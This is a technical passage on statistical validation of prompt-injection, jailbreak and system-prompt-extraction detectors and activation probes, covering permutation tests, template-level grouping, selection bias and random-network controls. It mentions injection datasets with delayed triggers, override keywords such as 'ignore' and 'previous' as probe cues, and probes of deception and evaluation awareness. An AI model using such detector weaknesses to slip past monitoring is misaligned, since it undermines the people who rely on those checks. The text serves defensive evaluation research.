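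Ungrouped examples can also fail to be exchangeable if the hypothesis is too weak. For example, an evaluator might shuffle language tags to test whether a detector has the same AUROC on English and French prompts. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) shows that such a shuffle tests whether the two groups have identical distributions, so it can reject too often when only the AUROCs are equal. The paper proposes dividing the difference in AUROC by its estimated standard error and recalculating both for every shuffle, which makes the test valid in large samples.

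### How few groups limit the p-value

In a group-level shuffle, the lowest possible p depends on the number of groups, so adding rows to existing groups doesn't lower it. If g of the G groups are attacks, the labels can be assigned in G! / (g!(G − g)!) ways, and the lowest possible p is 1 divided by that number.

Wadduwage and colleagues, who permute labels by "bucket", reached this limit with spectra of *Staphylococcus aureus*. Their 500 spectra came from only two resistant and three susceptible isolates. These isolates allow only ten labellings, so no classifier could have reached p = 0.05. Their three classifiers were 70% to 80% accurate but had p-values between 0.8 and 1.

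The limit doubles when both classes have the same number of groups and the pipeline retrains on each shuffle. Reversing every label then produces a mirror-image classifier with the same score, so the reversed labelling ties with the true one.

| Attack and benign groups | Possible labellings | Lowest p, fixed detector | Lowest p, retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
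| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 10 and 10 | 184,756 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 |

A bucket-level test can also miss real skill when the buckets are easy to recognise. Wadduwage's team trained classifiers to separate images of the digits 0 to 4 from images of 5 to 9, with each digit as a bucket. A small convolutional network was 98.5% accurate, but p was 0.91 because any other division of the ten digits was just as easy to learn. The team then added a genuine cue by rotating the images of 0 to 4 by about 45 degrees. The network's p-value fell to 0.008, but a small vision transformer still had p = 0.34 with 97% accuracy. Its scores on shuffled labels were already so high that the cue could lift its real score only slightly above them. If a row-level split gives a large group-level p-value, the evaluator should repeat the test with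 whole groups held out before concluding that the detector has no skill.

### Choosing the unit in a security dataset

An evaluator first has to find the groups. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a time-series archive, uses hashes to count test series that also occur in the training set, and checks whether identical series have different labels. It also checks for subjects, devices or recording sessions that occur on both sides of a split, and classes the split as leaking, clean or unknown. For prompts, exact hashes find only identical texts. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a benchmark of jailbreak detectors, removes duplicates within and across its datasets, but this can still leave different requests that share a template. Developers should record each row's template, source document and conversation when they build the dataset, since these are hard to reconstruct later.

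A shuffle should swap labels between the units that were originally labeled. If every prompt made from a template counts as an attack, the label was given to the template, so all its prompts must share the same label in each shuffle.

| Structure of the data | How to shuffle | What to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Variants of one document | One new label per document | Whole documents |
| Prompts from one template | One new label per template | Whole templates |
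| Conversation labelled as a whole | One new label per conversation | Whole conversations |
| Conversation labelled turn by turn | Exchange whole label sequences between conversations of equal length | Whole conversations |
| Attack and benign versions of one request | Swap labels within the request | Whole requests |
| Several source datasets | Shuffle within each dataset | One dataset at a time |

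*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) phrases each injection's goal in two ways, one that acts immediately and one that waits for a trigger. The developers split the data 80/20 by pair, which keeps both phrasings on the same side of the split. Since both are attacks, a label shuffle should also move their labels together. If the same host document carried several injections, all rows that shared either an injection or a host would have to form one group.

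Grouping all examples that share any part would sometimes merge the whole dataset. *The Model's Tell* (2026) describes a detector of attempts to extract a system prompt or retrieved documents. Each attack combines a protected text with an attack template, and both recur in many combinations. The evaluation therefore has separate test sets for unseen texts, unseen templates and both at once. A protected text can occur with either label, but a template appears only in attacks. A label shuffle should therefore give each template, and each benign query, one new label wherever it occurs.

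When it is unclear which unit to shuffle, the larger one is usually safer. Winkler and colleagues found that unnecessary restrictions reduced power slightly, whereas ignoring real dependence made the test invalid. They also exchange only blocks of the same size and structure. If each attack template has 50 rows and each benign document has one, swapping their labels would change the number of attack rows from shuffle to shuffle. To avoid this, the evaluator can sample the same number of rows from every group or swap labels only between groups of similar size.

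Results should report the number of groups as well as the number of rows. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) presents a benchmark for AI tutors and splits its data by family. The benchmark has 2,268 test items, which are variants from 252 families. If the variants within a family behave almost identically, the test set is about as informative as 252 independent items.

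## Why might a shuffled-label result differ from chance?

Shuffled scores don't always centre on 0.5, even when the labels are swapped between the right units. Possible causes are duplicates on both sides of a split, a search for the best result, a step that used the labels before the shuffle, the metric, the cross-validation scheme and too little data. Some of these are faults in the pipeline, but others are harmless as long as the real score is compared with the shuffled scores and not with 0.5.

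### The best of many useless heads

An earlier example put the best of 1,000 useless attention heads at an AUROC of about 0.69. That figure comes from a short calculation. On 50 attacks and 50 benign inputs, the AUROC of a useless head is roughly normal, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation σ = 0.058. If k such heads are independent, the highest AUROC has an expected value of

0.5 + σz,

where z is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads. For that number z is about 3.25, so the best head is expected to reach 0.5 + 0.058 × 3.25 ≈ 0.69.

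Reporting the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC also raises the score expected by chance, because every score below 0.5 is reflected above it. A normal variable lies 0.80 standard deviations from its mean on average, so with a standard deviation of 0.058, the expected score of a single useless head rises to 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.058 ≈ 0.55. Reflecting the scores of every head has nearly the same effect as searching twice as many heads.

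| Useless heads searched | 50 + 50 inputs, direction fixed | 50 + 50 inputs, better direction | 1,000 + 1,000 inputs, better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 1,024 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

More data reduces the effect of selecting the best feature much more than a shorter list of candidates does. On Noël's 1,000 tool calls by Llama, the best of 128 useless features would be expected to reach an AUROC of only about 0.56, even when scored in whichever direction works better. Selection therefore can't explain the AUROC of 0.761 that smoothness reached in its best layer.

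Real heads are correlated, which lowers the expected maximum. Under a label shuffle, the correlation between two heads' AUROCs equals the rank correlation between their scores. If that correlation is ρ for every pair, the expected maximum is 0.5 + σz√(1 − ρ). With 1,024 heads, it falls from 0.69 to 0.63 at ρ = 0.5, and to 0.56 at ρ = 0.9. In a real model, correlations vary from pair to pair, so this formula can't give the exact expected maximum. Repeating the head selection on shuffled labels measures that maximum directly.

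Each shuffle must give all heads and layers the same permuted labels, since separate shuffles would make them look independent and the null too high. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), which looks for the depth at which information about protein pockets appears in a model, also uses the same permutation for all layers. It accepts an onset only when five adjacent layers exceed their thresholds, and it counts false onsets by applying the same rule to the scores across layers in each shuffled run. With a rule like this, separate shuffles would instead make false onsets look rarer than they are, because five independent layers would rarely all score high by chance.

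*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) searches a large set of features, extracted from a model's activations, for the one whose mean differs most between two groups of texts. The largest difference was 31.55 with the real labels, while the largest difference in each of 200 shuffles averaged 1.43. The feature with the largest difference can change from shuffle to shuffle, but the comparison is still valid because it compares one maximum with other maxima.

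### A measured case

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the effect of such a search on four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The main task was to distinguish 42 famous athletes from 42 invented ones, using the model's activations at the end of a question about each. This tests a model's familiarity with names, which is relevant to hallucination but not to attacks. The detectors were two measures of how widely activity is spread across neurons, and neither required training. The reported score was the highest from any layer and either measure, in whichever direction scored higher.

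Brzezinka shuffled the labels 10,000 times and repeated the whole search in each shuffle. For the untrained measures, the shuffled scores averaged around 0.65, and their 95th percentiles ranged from 0.701 to 0.715 across the four models. For a trained probe, with the best layer also chosen anew in each of 1,000 shuffles, the 95th percentiles were 0.721 to 0.742. The untrained measures scored 0.946 to 0.984 on the real labels, and no shuffle reached those scores. A single shuffle had given 0.62 to 0.64, which would have been too low a threshold.

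These numbers fit the calculation above. With 42 examples in each class, σ is 0.063, so choosing the direction is enough to produce a null of 0.55. The models have 32 to 60 layers, and two measures per layer give 64 to 120 candidates. If the candidates were independent, the expected maximum would be 0.66 to 0.68. A mean near 0.65 is slightly lower, as expected if neighbouring layers give similar results.

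Selection inflates the real scores by much less than the 0.15 it adds with shuffled labels, so subtracting 0.15 from them would overcorrect. When Brzezinka chose the layer and measure on half of the names and tested them on the other half, the AUROC averaged 0.928 to 0.970 over 200 splits, at most 0.02 below the original figures. Selection adds most when the candidates are noise, and very little when several layers already separate the classes almost perfectly.

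Two other studies found the same when the signal was strong. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), every layer beyond the first 30% of the network had an AUROC above 0.996, so choosing the best one could add at most 0.004. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports an optimistic bias of 0.010 or less from layer selection, and its random-label runs scored 0.500 ± 0.003.

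### Choosing on separate data

A shuffled-label test that repeats the search gives a valid p-value, but the reported score is still inflated. Avoiding that inflation requires making the selection on data that aren't used for the final score. Gupta and Tembey froze PIShield's layer after comparing validation accuracy, and picked Attention Tracker's heads using 30 normal sentences and 30 synthetic injections. With only 60 examples to rank heads, some may have been selected by chance. Those heads would have no advantage on new data, so they would tend to lower the test score.

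If examples share features such as names, those features have to be kept separate between selection and measurement too. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of heads that copy names, uses different names and sentence templates for selecting the heads, preparing the intervention and measuring its effect. If the prompts had differed but used the same names, a head's response to one name could have carried over from selection to measurement.

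When data is limited, nested cross-validation is an alternative. An inner round makes the choices within each training set, and an outer round scores the result on examples that the inner round never used. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does this for a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, then reruns the entire procedure on 200 label shuffles per layer. Those shuffles account for the tuning within a layer. Testing a claim about the best layer would also require taking the highest score across layers for each shuffle.

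### Reversed detectors

Reporting AUROC in whichever scoring direction gives the higher value can raise the null and hide a serious failure. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, fitted a direction in a small Qwen model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Its AUROC was 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. Reversing the scoring direction for the negated statements would change 0.079 to 0.921 and hide the fact that the detector usually ranks negated falsehoods above negated truths.

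The same thing happens with jailbreak detectors. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), linear probes on attention features scored between 0.01 and 0.08 on Japanese prompts, which were unlike their training data. Flipping the rankings after the fact would make these results look excellent, but in use, the probes as trained would rank attacks as safer than harmless prompts.

Flipping a detector's scores to report the better of two directions produces many results just above 0.5 and none below. *The Model's Tell* applies detectors trained on one language model to others. Sixteen of the transfers have an AUROC between 0.501 and 0.544, and no transfer is below 0.5. If the weak transfers had no skill, some should have been below 0.5, so the figures may show the better of two directions. The weak transfers may instead all retain a little skill.

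Setting the direction on training data corrects this. Vicidomini does so before scoring the held-out folds, and repeats the search through 29 layers for each of 200 shuffles. On 45 pairs of true and false statements, the shuffled-label scores had a mean of 0.588 and a 95th percentile of 0.664, while the real score was 0.938.

### Labels used before the shuffle

Selecting features with the full dataset's labels before cross-validation inflates the detector's score, just as choosing an attention head on the test set does. The shuffled-label score rises too only if the selection is repeated after each shuffle. If the labels are shuffled only after selection, a shuffled-label score at chance doesn't rule out this inflation.

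Scaling can raise the null in the same way if it uses class averages. Scaling all inputs by their overall mean and spread doesn't use labels, so it can't have this effect, although developers should still compute those values on the training set.

Neuroimaging researchers met this problem early because brain scans yield many features from few people. In *Deep Learning in Current Neuroimaging*, Jiménez-Mesa, Suckling and colleagues (2021) compared shuffling labels before feature extraction with shuffling them afterward. Their pipeline compressed each person's data with an autoencoder, a network that doesn't use the labels, and then with partial least squares, which does. One comparison was between carriers and non-carriers of a causal mutation among 246 people from families with inherited Alzheimer's disease. The team measured accuracy on the training data.

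| Where feature extraction took place | Real accuracy | Mean shuffled accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated in every shuffle | 63.0% | 56.4% | 6.6 points |
| Once, before the shuffles | 65.5% | 51.8% | 13.7 points |

Moving the extraction out of the loop doubled the apparent margin, though part of the change may come from the autoencoder, which also moved out. The p-value hardly changed, from 0.002 to 0.001, because the real accuracy was well above the null either way. The same move could have made a weaker result significant. Fitting every label-using step inside the training folds, and shuffling before the first of them, avoids this problem.

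### Metrics that are high by default

Accuracy, F1 and average precision can stay high on shuffled labels when attacks are common. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a company preprint on a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks, reports an F1 of 84.44% and an AUROC of 0.5146 for its random-label control. About 73% of the 12,111 test samples are attacks, so flagging every sample would also give an F1 of 84.44%. The F1 alone would look like substantial skill or a substantial leak, but the AUROC is close to chance.

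However, the F1 of 84.44% doesn't quite match the procedure the preprint describes, which scores the detector's existing verdicts against shuffled labels. At its two published operating points, the detector flags about 70% and 73% of the samples, which would give an expected F1 of roughly 71% or 73%. The higher value suggests that every sample was flagged, perhaps because the threshold was picked again to maximise F1 on the shuffled labels.

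The control that Goehausen and Sousa describe can't show that the detector isn't exploiting leakage between rows, though they conclude that it isn't. If the scores are fixed and only the labels are permuted, the expected AUROC is exactly 0.5 however the scores were produced. Their evaluation software also supports retraining on shuffled labels, which could reveal such a leak. If the samples are independent, the AUROC of 0.5146 is about 2.5 standard deviations above 0.5, and a single shuffle would score that high less than 1% of the time. It would be worth running more shuffles.

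### Cross-validation below chance

Leave-one-out cross-validation scores each example with a model trained on all the others. With 50 attacks and 50 benign inputs, the training set is 49.5% attacks when an attack is left out and 50.5% when a benign input is left out. A model that learns nothing from the features tends to predict the base rate of its training set. When it does, every attack gets a slightly lower score than every benign input, and the AUROC over the pooled scores is 0. For the same reason, a classifier that always predicts the most common training label has 0% accuracy on balanced data, as *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) reports, citing earlier work by Kohavi.

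Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) measured this effect with random features and random labels in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. Logistic regression had a mean AUROC of 0.23. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose predictions drift less towards the base rate, averaged 0.48. Larger folds weaken the bias but may not remove it.

Giving every fold the same share of attacks removes the bias, but the examples don't always divide evenly. When one example is left out, Austin and colleagues propose also dropping a random training example of the opposite class, which keeps the class balance of the training set constant. On 49 public datasets with their real labels, this raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. Several datasets had scored 0 under ordinary leave-one-out, and none scored below 0.4 after the correction.

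A score below 0.5 on the real labels can instead come from the structure of the data. *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020) uses synthetic data whose structure leads classifiers to the wrong answer on unseen examples. One neural network was over 90% accurate with few cross-validation folds but well below 50% with many. Shuffling the labels would break that structure, so the shuffled scores would not show the same reversal. If real and shuffled scores are both low, the cross-validation scheme is the likelier cause.

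### Too few examples or shuffles

Brzezinka also tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly about the 42 famous athletes. For the largest model, one definition of a correct answer left only five athletes in the smaller class. A probe trained on labels shuffled once, with the best layer chosen again, scored 0.870, while the real probe reached only 0.805. With five examples against 37, σ is 0.139, so searching about 50 independent layers should produce a score of roughly 0.85 from noise. The shuffled score of 0.870 is therefore not evidence of a leak. The only reliable fix is to collect more examples of the rarer class.

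Using too few shuffles can also make a significant result impossible. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), which probes a model for conflicts between its context and its memory, used 100 label shuffles, so the lowest possible p-value was about 0.01. That is too high for any layer to be significant after correction for the number of layers tested. Testing 21 layers separately at an overall level of 0.05 requires at least 419 shuffles with the Bonferroni correction.

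### Finding the cause

An evaluator can usually locate the cause by changing one part of the pipeline and running the shuffles again.

| Change | Cause, if the null then returns to 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Average over more shuffles | Sampling noise |
| Replace accuracy, F1 or average precision with AUROC | The metric's own chance level |
| Fix the direction beforehand | Direction flipping |
| Fix the layer, head or threshold beforehand | Selection |
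| Fit label-using steps on training folds only | Preprocessing |
| Give every training set the same class balance | Cross-validation bias |
| Hold out whole documents or templates | Duplicate leakage |

A shuffled-label result may be above chance because the shuffle was designed to keep some information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trains probes to read a running answer from a model at each position in a sequence. For the control, it swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, so each label keeps its position and a probe can still learn which answers are common at which positions. In a task with six possible answers, a probe can reach 17.7% accuracy from position alone, compared with 16.7% for uniform guessing. The control probes averaged between 17.5% and 17.9%, close to the accuracy expected from position alone.

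Such a null can be checked by calculating what the retained information can achieve on its own. For example, if a detector evaluation shuffles labels within each source dataset, the shuffled score can be compared with that of a classifier that sees only the dataset's name. If the two scores are about the same, the pipeline is probably sound, and the real detector has to beat that level. A clearly higher shuffled score means the labels are still leaking in some other way.

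## Does the signal come from the trained model or from the probe?

A probe can pass a shuffled-label test using only information that was already in the language model's input. Activations carry a lot of information about the input, including which tokens it contains. Even if the model did not represent jailbreaks, a probe could recover words such as "ignore" and "previous" from its activations and learn from labelled examples that they indicate an attack. More generally, if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task that depends on the input.

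Developers often choose probes because they expect the model to recognise attacks in unfamiliar wording. A probe that relies on keywords doesn't provide this benefit, though that may not matter to an operator who only wants to block attacks like those in the test set. Developers can check where the signal comes from in two main ways. They can give the probe a random task that it can solve only by memorising, or give it the activations of a network with random weights.

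### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the first check for probes of grammar. Its main task was part-of-speech tagging. The probe read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and assigned each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb.

The control task assigns one random tag to each distinct word in the vocabulary, with roughly the same tag frequencies as in the real data. A word has the same tag every time it occurs, whatever its context. ELMo can't have learned this mapping, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. The highest achievable accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

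Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large multilayer probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. This low selectivity shows that the large probe could have achieved much of its accuracy on real tags by memorising words, since many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, but it doesn't prove that the probe did so.

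Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it didn't reliably help. At a dropout rate of 0.4, the large probe's selectivity was 4.1 points. Shrinking the hidden layer worked better, as did stronger weight decay or less training data with the right settings. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large probe was slightly more accurate on the random labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

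### Why a plain label shuffle doesn't measure memorisation

If the word "bank" occurs 100 times, a plain shuffle gives each occurrence its own random tag. The training tags don't help predict the test tags, so held-out accuracy falls to chance for any probe, however flexible. A control task gives all 100 occurrences the same random tag, so a probe can memorise the tag in training and use it in testing. A high score in the document-level shuffle described earlier exposed a leak in the split, but a control task repeats words across the split on purpose.

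*To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, includes a random-label test. Its probes distinguished activations from models given the real image from those given no image, with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.99 in the best layer. With random labels on 1,000 of the same activation vectors, accuracy averaged across layers was between 0.478 and 0.486 for three models. This rules out that any two groups of activations are separable on held-out data, but it doesn't limit what the probe could memorise.

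*The Model's Tell* draws a stronger conclusion from the same kind of test. After retraining on shuffled labels, its probes for detecting attempts to extract a system prompt had AUROCs between 0.500 and 0.521, counting the better of the two scoring directions each time. The paper takes this as confirmation that the probes don't memorise specific samples, but a probe that only memorised would also pass this test. The probes' performance with true labels on unseen texts and attack templates is better evidence against memorisation.

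### When the activations make memorising easy

Selectivity has its own weakness, which Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found in *Probing via Prompting* when they compared three ways of reading parts of speech from GPT-2. Two were ordinary probes. The third, prompting, keeps GPT-2's weights fixed and trains 200 artificial input vectors, placed before the text, to make GPT-2 itself output the tag. Li and colleagues ran all three on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

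| Method | Real task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 | Real task, random GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 points | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 points | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Logistic regression | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 points | 38.84% | 35.76% |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it learns the most on its own. The results on the random network suggest the opposite, because prompting barely beat the 12.58% accuracy from always giving the most common tag, while the multilayer probe reached 47.89%.

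Control accuracy depends partly on how easily a method can read a word's identity from the activations, and a trained model can make that easy. Control accuracy with prompting fell from 74.48% on the trained GPT-2 to 7.66% on the random one, and both probes also lost accuracy. If random labels measured the probe alone, as the control task assumes, control accuracy would have been about the same on both networks.

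Hewitt and Liang had seen a similar effect between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate at tagging with ELMo's first layer than with its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggested that word identity is easier to access in the first layer.

The random network is also a biased control for prompting. The artificial vectors can affect the output only by passing through the network's layers, and Li and colleagues suggest that random layers hinder learning. An ordinary probe avoids this problem because it is trained directly on the activations. So neither result shows which method is best. Selectivity is still useful for a given probe on a given set of activations, because it shows how much the probe could have achieved by memorising. It is much less reliable for ranking layers, models or different ways of reading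 them.

### Adapting the control to a different shortcut

A control task can attach random labels to anything a probe might recognise. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, use position in a text instead of word identity. They take activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B while the models reason through a question step by step, and copy one activation vector at a time into a second run where the model must answer immediately. A vector counts as "recovering" if the second run produces the right answer, and as "failed" if it doesn't.

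A linear probe learns to predict this label from the vector. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept each question's vectors in the same cross-validation fold, and the AUROC averaged 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen over 25 tasks. But vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score above chance by estimating a vector's position in the reasoning and predicting that position's success rate.

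The origin control gives every vector at a given position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by recognising the position. The within-position control shuffles the true labels among vectors at the same position, separately within each fold. This keeps each position's success rate but randomises which questions succeed there.

| Labels | Llama AUROC | Selectivity | Qwen AUROC | Selectivity |
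|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.836 | | 0.796 | |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.284 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The within-position control matches the suspected shortcut more closely because it preserves the real link between position and success. The probe reaches an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.55 from that link, so position can't explain most of the real scores. The origin control scores higher because its labels make position fully predictive, unlike in the real data.

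Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, but a positive value isn't always good evidence of skill. On a set of questions about causes, Qwen's probe had an AUROC of 0.524 and a selectivity of 0.042, so the control scored about 0.482. Nearly half of that selectivity arose because the control happened to score below chance. Neither control fixes the token at each position, so a probe could still gain by recognising numerals, for example.

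### Replacing the trained weights

The second check, the random-network control, keeps the architecture, the inputs and the probe but replaces the trained weights with random ones. A probe of this network can still score well because random weights preserve much of the input.

The simplest case is a network with no layers, only a random vector e_v for each token v. If token v occurs c_v times in a prompt of n tokens, the average activation is

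h = (1/n) Σ c_v e_v.

A linear probe with weight vector w then computes

w · h = (1/n) Σ c_v (w · e_v).

This is a weighted word count, in which token v has the weight w · e_v. If the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the dataset has distinct tokens, random vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so the probe can give each token any weight. This makes it as powerful as a keyword classifier, even though the network has learned nothing. Random layers mix the vectors further but often leave enough of this structure for a probe to use.

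*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features of text in individual activation dimensions of trained models and randomly initialised copies. The average score was 0.801 for a trained Qwen model and 0.608 for its random copy, and 0.844 and 0.679 for Mistral. The paper attributes the amount by which the random copies score above 0.5 to similarities between input embeddings that pass through the random layers. It used one random initialisation per model, so these figures don't show how much the scores vary between random networks.

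A high score on a network with random weights means the benchmark can be solved from statistics of the input, without anything the model learned. It doesn't show that the trained model lacks the concept, or that its probe uses the same cues. Random weights can even score higher than trained ones. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a pretrained model of brain recordings averaged 0.570 on one dataset, while versions with random weights averaged 0.667, although pretraining helped on another dataset.

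A large gap in favour of the trained network shows that its weights contribute to the score, but they may only help the probe recognise related words. Trained models give such words similar vectors, so a probe that learned from "bomb" may also react to "explosive". Random vectors lack this similarity. Training would then make the probe a better keyword detector, but not a detector of harmful intent.

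Probe scores vary from one random network to another, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trains its probes on 100 random reinitialisations of BERT and tests the trained model's score against all of them. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value under the formula given earlier is 1/101.

### A test on sparse autoencoders

The most detailed of these tests concerns sparse autoencoders, not attack detectors. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and approximates each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. Researchers hope each latent corresponds to a recognisable concept. To check, they often have a language model write an explanation of when a latent is active, then measure how well the explanation predicts the latent's activity on new text.

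Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a copy with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
- a similar copy that kept the trained token embeddings
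- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had a different vector every time it occurred

Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens of text and used 32 latents at a time. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations for a random sample of 100 latents from each autoencoder. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether those were the tokens that activated the latent. Its answers were summarised as an AUROC.

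In the largest Pythia model, the AUROC curves for the trained and random networks overlapped across layers, while the version with noise in place of embeddings stayed near chance. Random networks scored relatively low in the smallest models, but their gap with trained networks narrowed as model size increased. Trained and random networks also tended to be closer to each other than to the noise version in how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed their activations. On these metrics, giving each token a consistent vector mattered far more than training the weights.

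Heap and colleagues suggest a possible reason and support it with small simulations. Suppose an input vector is a mixture of a few active features, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the features' directions but leaves the same few active, so a sparse autoencoder can still find them. They also show that random networks may add some sparse structure of their own, and they leave open which effect dominates.

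In the trained model, latents in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, as more abstract concepts would, while in the random networks they stayed tied to one token or a few. So the result is evidence against the metrics, but it doesn't show that sparse autoencoders find nothing the model learned in training. The tests covered only one family of models and one text dataset.

Other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines how each latent after a computation depends on each latent before it. These dependencies were always substantially sparser in the trained networks.

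### Random directions and projections

Some controls randomise part of the probe and leave the trained model alone. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) replaces a learned direction with a random one. The learned direction separates test prompts from ordinary user chats with an AUROC of at least 0.7, while random directions stay near 0.5 in every layer of six models. Their average AUROC would be 0.5 on any data, because a direction and its reverse are equally likely to be drawn and their AUROCs add up to 1. The narrow spread around 0.5 is more informative, since it shows that few random directions separate the two groups. But a direction fitted to a random network could also beat random directions, so this control doesn't show that the useful direction comes from the model's training.

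The result can be very different when a trained classifier follows the random part. The detector in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* inserts three learned vectors into the input and uses a linear classifier to read the model's response. On 200 prompts, random vectors of the same length produced a much weaker response than the learned ones (0.046 against 1.008) but a slightly higher AUROC (0.944 against 0.931). Learning the vectors therefore did not improve the separation on this data, and the detector's skill must have come from the model or the linear classifier.

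*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a control that multiplies each activation vector by a random matrix, reducing it to 64 numbers. Such projections roughly preserve distances between vectors, so a probe should keep much of its accuracy. The control measures how much information survives compression. It is not a null, so a high score is no reason to doubt the original probe.

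*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) freezes parts of the autoencoder at random values. The fully trained versions reconstructed activations significantly better than the partly frozen ones in all 30 comparisons, but did significantly better on probing and editing tasks in only 41 of 60. Each version had three training runs, so some of the other 19 comparisons may involve differences too small for the test to detect.

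### Both controls on a jailbreak probe

A control task needs something that recurs in both the training and test sets, and in jailbreak data this is often the template. Suppose an evaluator has 40 templates, such as role-play scenes and translation requests, with 50 prompts from each. A prompt counts as an attack if the request inside the template is harmful. Attacks make up 80% of the prompts in half of the templates and 20% in the other half. The probe has an AUROC of 0.95 when both sets include prompts from every template.

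For the equivalent of the origin control, the evaluator gives each template one random label and retrains the probe. With thousands of dimensions and only 40 templates, a linear probe would probably score close to 1, which would make its selectivity about −0.05. That score would show that the probe can identify templates, but not how much identifying them helps it predict the true labels.

The within-template version shuffles the true labels among prompts that share a template, separately in the training and test sets. A probe that recognises every template and predicts its attack rate would place 80% of the attacks and 20% of the benign prompts in the higher-scoring group. Its AUROC would be (1 + 0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.80, by the formula for a single threshold. The real probe's selectivity is then 0.15, so the probe responds to something besides the template, but the template alone could account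 for two thirds of its margin over chance.

| Labels | Templates shared between training and test | Whole templates held out |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.95 | Must be measured |
| One random label per template | Close to 1 | About 0.5 |
| True labels shuffled within templates | About 0.80 | About 0.5, or higher if attack-heavy templates resemble each other |
| True labels shuffled across all prompts | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

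When the evaluator holds out whole templates, memorising them no longer helps, so any probe scores at chance on the template control. Selectivity would then be high whenever the real score was high, regardless of the probe's capacity. The evaluator should compute selectivity on the split where training and test data share templates, and report the held-out score separately.

For the random-network control, the evaluator can redraw each weight matrix with its original mean and variance, as Heap and colleagues did. The evaluator keeps the same prompts, choice of layer and probe settings, and repeats the run for many random networks. If probes on these networks average 0.93, against 0.95 for the trained model, the benchmark barely tests what the model learned. If they average 0.70, the trained weights matter, but the evaluator still has to find out whether those weights do more than group similar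 words.

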